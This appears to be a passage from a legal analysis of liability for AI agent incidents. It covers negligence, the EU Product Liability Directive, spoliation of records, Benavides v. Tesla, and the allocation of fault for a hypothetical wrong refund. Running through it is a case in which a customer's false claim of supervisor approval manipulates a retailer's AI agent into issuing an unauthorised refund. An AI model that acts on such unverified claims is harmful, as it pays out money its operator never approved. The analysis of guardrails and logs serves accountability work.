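Most negligence claims depend on what the company knew or should have known. Suppose that in the three weeks before the invented incident, the guardrail had denied 25 refund requests in which a customer said a supervisor had agreed, and nobody had read the denials. The log entries would show that the information was available, and a court could find that a reasonable retailer would have looked at it. The retailer might reply that the 25 denials were scattered among hundreds of false alarms.

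American judges sometimes weigh such arguments with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A precaution is reasonable if its burden $B$ is less than the expected loss it would prevent:

$$B < P\times L$$

If reading the night's 60 denials takes two hours and costs €60, and would prevent a €300 loss every second night on average, the expected saving is €150 a night, so the retailer should have read them. If it would prevent one only once a month, the saving falls to about €10 a night and the retailer has a good defense. The log helps a court estimate the probability of a loss, $P$, because it shows how often the pattern appeared.

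Companies can't rely only on automated alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents. A court would therefore also want to see customer complaints and what staff did about them.

A breach of the retailer's own policy is useful evidence of negligence, but it doesn't automatically prove it. A €240 refund issued without approval breaks the retailer's €200 rule, but the law might not have required a rule that strict. If courts treated every broken internal rule as negligence, companies would have a reason to write fewer rules. The same log can also help the retailer by showing that it set a sensible limit and held large refunds for a person to approve. That defense is weaker if the approver was clicking through dozens of requests an hour.

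In US federal courts, a claimant can't use the retailer's later improvements, such as the stricter policy refunds-15, to prove that the retailer was negligent under refunds-14. The claimant can still use them for other purposes, for example if the retailer says that a stricter policy would have been impossible.

### Defective software under the new EU directive

Product liability requires proof that a defect caused the damage, but not proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules.

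The directive's rules on evidence make guardrail logs more valuable to injured people. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The directive's preamble gives a product without legally required logging as an example of this kind of failure.

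The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has, so a provider that never kept a guardrail log can truthfully say it has none to disclose. Unless another law required the log, the claimant then has to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. This gap narrows for high-risk AI systems once the AI Act's logging duties start to apply.

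The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If an agent on a home computer deleted a family's photographs, the directive could apply. A retailer's loss of €240 is purely financial and falls on a company, so the directive doesn't cover it, whatever the date.

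Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. A claimant should check the national statute and its start date before relying on these rules, because EU law generally doesn't let one private party enforce an untransposed directive against another. If a government misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't simply apply its presumptions. The Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, with disclosure rules for fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

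### When the records are gone

In the United States, a company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and loses electronic records that nobody can restore or replace, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court can do. If the court finds that the loss harmed the other side, it can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the claimant present evidence about the loss. It can tell a jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if it finds that the company intended to deprive the other side of them, which requires more than gross carelessness.

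Suppose the hypothetical retailer deletes its guardrail log after 14 days. If it had no reason to expect a dispute, the deletion probably breaks no duty. If a customer had threatened to sue on day 10, the retailer should have stopped the deletion.

The rule's focus on intent has some logic as a matter of probability. The loss of a log is evidence of fault only to the extent that companies at fault lose logs more often:

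$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{lost})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{lost})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{lost}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{lost}\mid\text{no fault})}$$

If a company had a 50% chance of being at fault before its logs were found to be missing, the loss may or may not change that estimate. If companies at fault lose their logs 30% of the time and other companies lose theirs 10% of the time, the loss raises the chance of fault to 75%. If every company deletes its logs after 14 days, the chance stays at 50%. The rule's weakness is that it leaves the injured person without evidence in the second case, even though they did not cause the loss.

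Courts respond strongly to deliberate concealment. In *Edwards v. 4JLJ* (2021), a dispute over overtime pay, the employer had wrongly said that it had no vehicle-tracking data. The court found that the employer had acted willfully to stop the workers from proving a point they had the burden of proving, and shifted that burden to the employer. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that a judge in a Florida state case against Tesla granted sanctions in October 2025 after finding that the company had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to produce records.

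### Benavides v. Tesla

Another case against Tesla shows how much a machine's records can matter, and how hard it is to determine their effect on a verdict. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

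The car had sent Tesla a snapshot of what its systems had detected. When the plaintiffs asked for it in 2023, Tesla searched its servers using identifiers for the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the police. Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* how a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the snapshot on a forensic copy within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. He had objected to a proposal to switch on the original computer because doing so could start automatic updates and overwrite the data. The same caution applies to restarting an agent's server after an incident.

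The plaintiffs asked the court to enter judgment against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proven. Judge Beth Bloom refused in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) because she found negligence but not enough evidence of intent. By the time of her order, in April 2025, the plaintiffs had all the data, and the trial was still three months away. She ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and testing the data under Rule 37(b), which covers disobeyed court orders.

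Both sides then relied on the recovered data. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a video made from it showed the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 miles an hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn the driver. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react.

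Tesla's request for a new trial (Tesla, 2025) adds that the detection came from a "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. Some guardrails can also run in an observation mode, in which "deny" in the log means only that the guardrail would have blocked the call. An investigator has to establish which mode the guardrail was in before citing a "deny" entry as proof that it blocked anything.

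Other records were relevant to whether Tesla knew of the danger. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. Each one disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. The judge also admitted reports of earlier accidents but told the jury to use them only to decide what Tesla had known.

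In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. About $200 million of that was punitive damages, and the rest was Tesla's share of roughly $129 million in compensation.

The missing data may have raised that figure. Tesla says that the plaintiffs accused it of a cover-up throughout the trial, and it quotes their main expert telling the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to one. But Tesla made these claims while arguing for a new trial, and jurors also heard about its marketing and its decision to let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), two vehicle-data experts pointed to factors like these rather than the missing data. The verdict doesn't break the figure down by reason, so nobody can separate the effects.

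Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief in July supporting the appeal. The case was still pending according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

### Who pays for the €240 refund

The retailer wouldn't sue over €240, but the same reasoning would apply to a loss of €240,000. Its simplest claim is against the customer, who received money they weren't owed. The payment ledger, the return record and the contract of sale could prove this without any evidence of how the agent reasoned. To show deception as well, the retailer would need to prove that the customer wrote the message and knew it was false.

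Claims against the model provider or the guardrail vendor depend mainly on their contracts. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report stating that standard contracts cap a vendor's damages at 12 months of fees. If the retailer pays its guardrail vendor €400 a month, it could recover at most €4,800 under such a cap, however large the loss.

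The guardrail vendor has a strong defense on this refund. Policy refunds-14 required an approval above €200, the log shows one, and the guardrail allowed the call as instructed. The retailer has a better case on the two wrong refunds with no log entry. The vendor may have broken the contract if its software failed to check those calls, but the retailer was probably at fault if it had given the agent a second route to the payment service.

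The model provider's legal position depends on what it promised. A provider that advertised resistance to manipulation would be easier to sue than one that told customers to verify every claim about approvals. The replay result is most useful here. In the investigator's replays, the false message raised the rate of wrong refunds from 4% to 40%, so there is at least a 90% chance that this wrong refund would not have happened without the message.

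Courts in the United States and England decide most civil cases on whether a fact is more likely than not, meaning more than 50% probable. The 90% figure clears that easily, and so does the lower end of its margin of error, 59%. Put another way, the excess fraction passes 50% whenever the suspected cause more than doubles the risk:

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}>\frac12\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\frac{p_1}{p_0}>2$$

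Here the risk rose tenfold. Some American courts have used this doubling test in cases about toxic substances. Others reject it as a fixed rule, because a rate for a group may not apply to an individual case. Some countries set a higher standard of proof. German judges, for example, must generally be convinced that a fact is true, so a 59% probability alone wouldn't be enough.

Even if a court accepts the 90% figure, it knows only that the message mattered. The retailer still has to connect the loss to something the defendant did wrong, which requires a different comparison for each defendant.

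| Possible defendant | Comparison that tests its part in the refund | What the court must also decide |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | the same agent with and without the false message | whether the customer knew the claim was false |
| Model provider | the model as supplied and one that meets the promised standard | what the provider promised |
| Guardrail vendor | the guardrail as supplied and one that works as specified | who wrote the policy and set the limits |

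If the retailer is the defendant, for example in a claim by another customer, the comparison is between its agent with and without the instruction to check returns. That comparison also gave 90% in the earlier replay. Both causes can meet the legal test, because one loss can have several necessary causes in law. A court dividing responsibility would look instead at how badly each party behaved.

A case that depends on several findings can be more likely false than true even when each finding is more likely true than not. Suppose a court thinks it 90% likely that the message caused the refund and 55% likely that the model's weakness broke the provider's promise. If the two findings are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.90 × 0.55, or 49.5%, so a strong replay result doesn't make up for the weak evidence of a broken promise. American courts usually have jurors decide each element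 separately, so the retailer could still win even though its case as a whole is slightly more likely false than true.

### Should good logging earn legal protection?

A company that keeps thorough logs may be creating evidence that can be used against it. In a hypothetical case, someone with a €100,000 claim against the company has a 60% chance of proving it with a full log and a 30% chance without one. Keeping the log raises the company's expected payment from €30,000 to €60,000, so a purely self-interested company might log less.

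Legal protection could change that calculation. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognized security framework a defense against some data breach claims. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defense to companies that follow a recognized framework for managing AI risks. A law on agents could go further and reduce damages for any company that kept complete, tamper-evident logs. Supporters could argue that such a law would benefit everyone, including people harmed in later incidents, by creating records that would otherwise not exist.

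The objection is that companies would log to defend themselves. They might carefully record warnings and approvals but leave out complaints, ignored denials and doubts in the reasoning trace. In a court filing, Tesla lists an audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash, and cites them to argue that the driver alone was at fault. A retailer could send every refund to J. Moreau for approval so that the log always named someone other than the company, even though people approve most of the requests they see.

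A discount on damages also disadvantages victims. If good logs halved the damages in the example, the company's expected payment would fall back to €30,000, so it would have no reason to avoid logging. But the injured person would on average receive no more than without a log. A penalty for missing records works better. If a missing log shifted the burden of proof and raised the claimant's chance of winning to 70%, the company would expect to pay €70,000 without the log and €60,000 with it. The company would then keep the log, and the victim would benefit from it.

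The objection is therefore mostly right about reduced damages, but other rewards remain possible. Courts could presume that a log is authentic if the company had lodged the log's cryptographic fingerprints with an outside party before the dispute. That would save an honest company the cost of proving its records genuine, without excusing any wrongdoing they show. The presumption should cover only the fields that the law or a standard prescribes, including denials. The company should lose it if an outside ledger shows that entries are missing.
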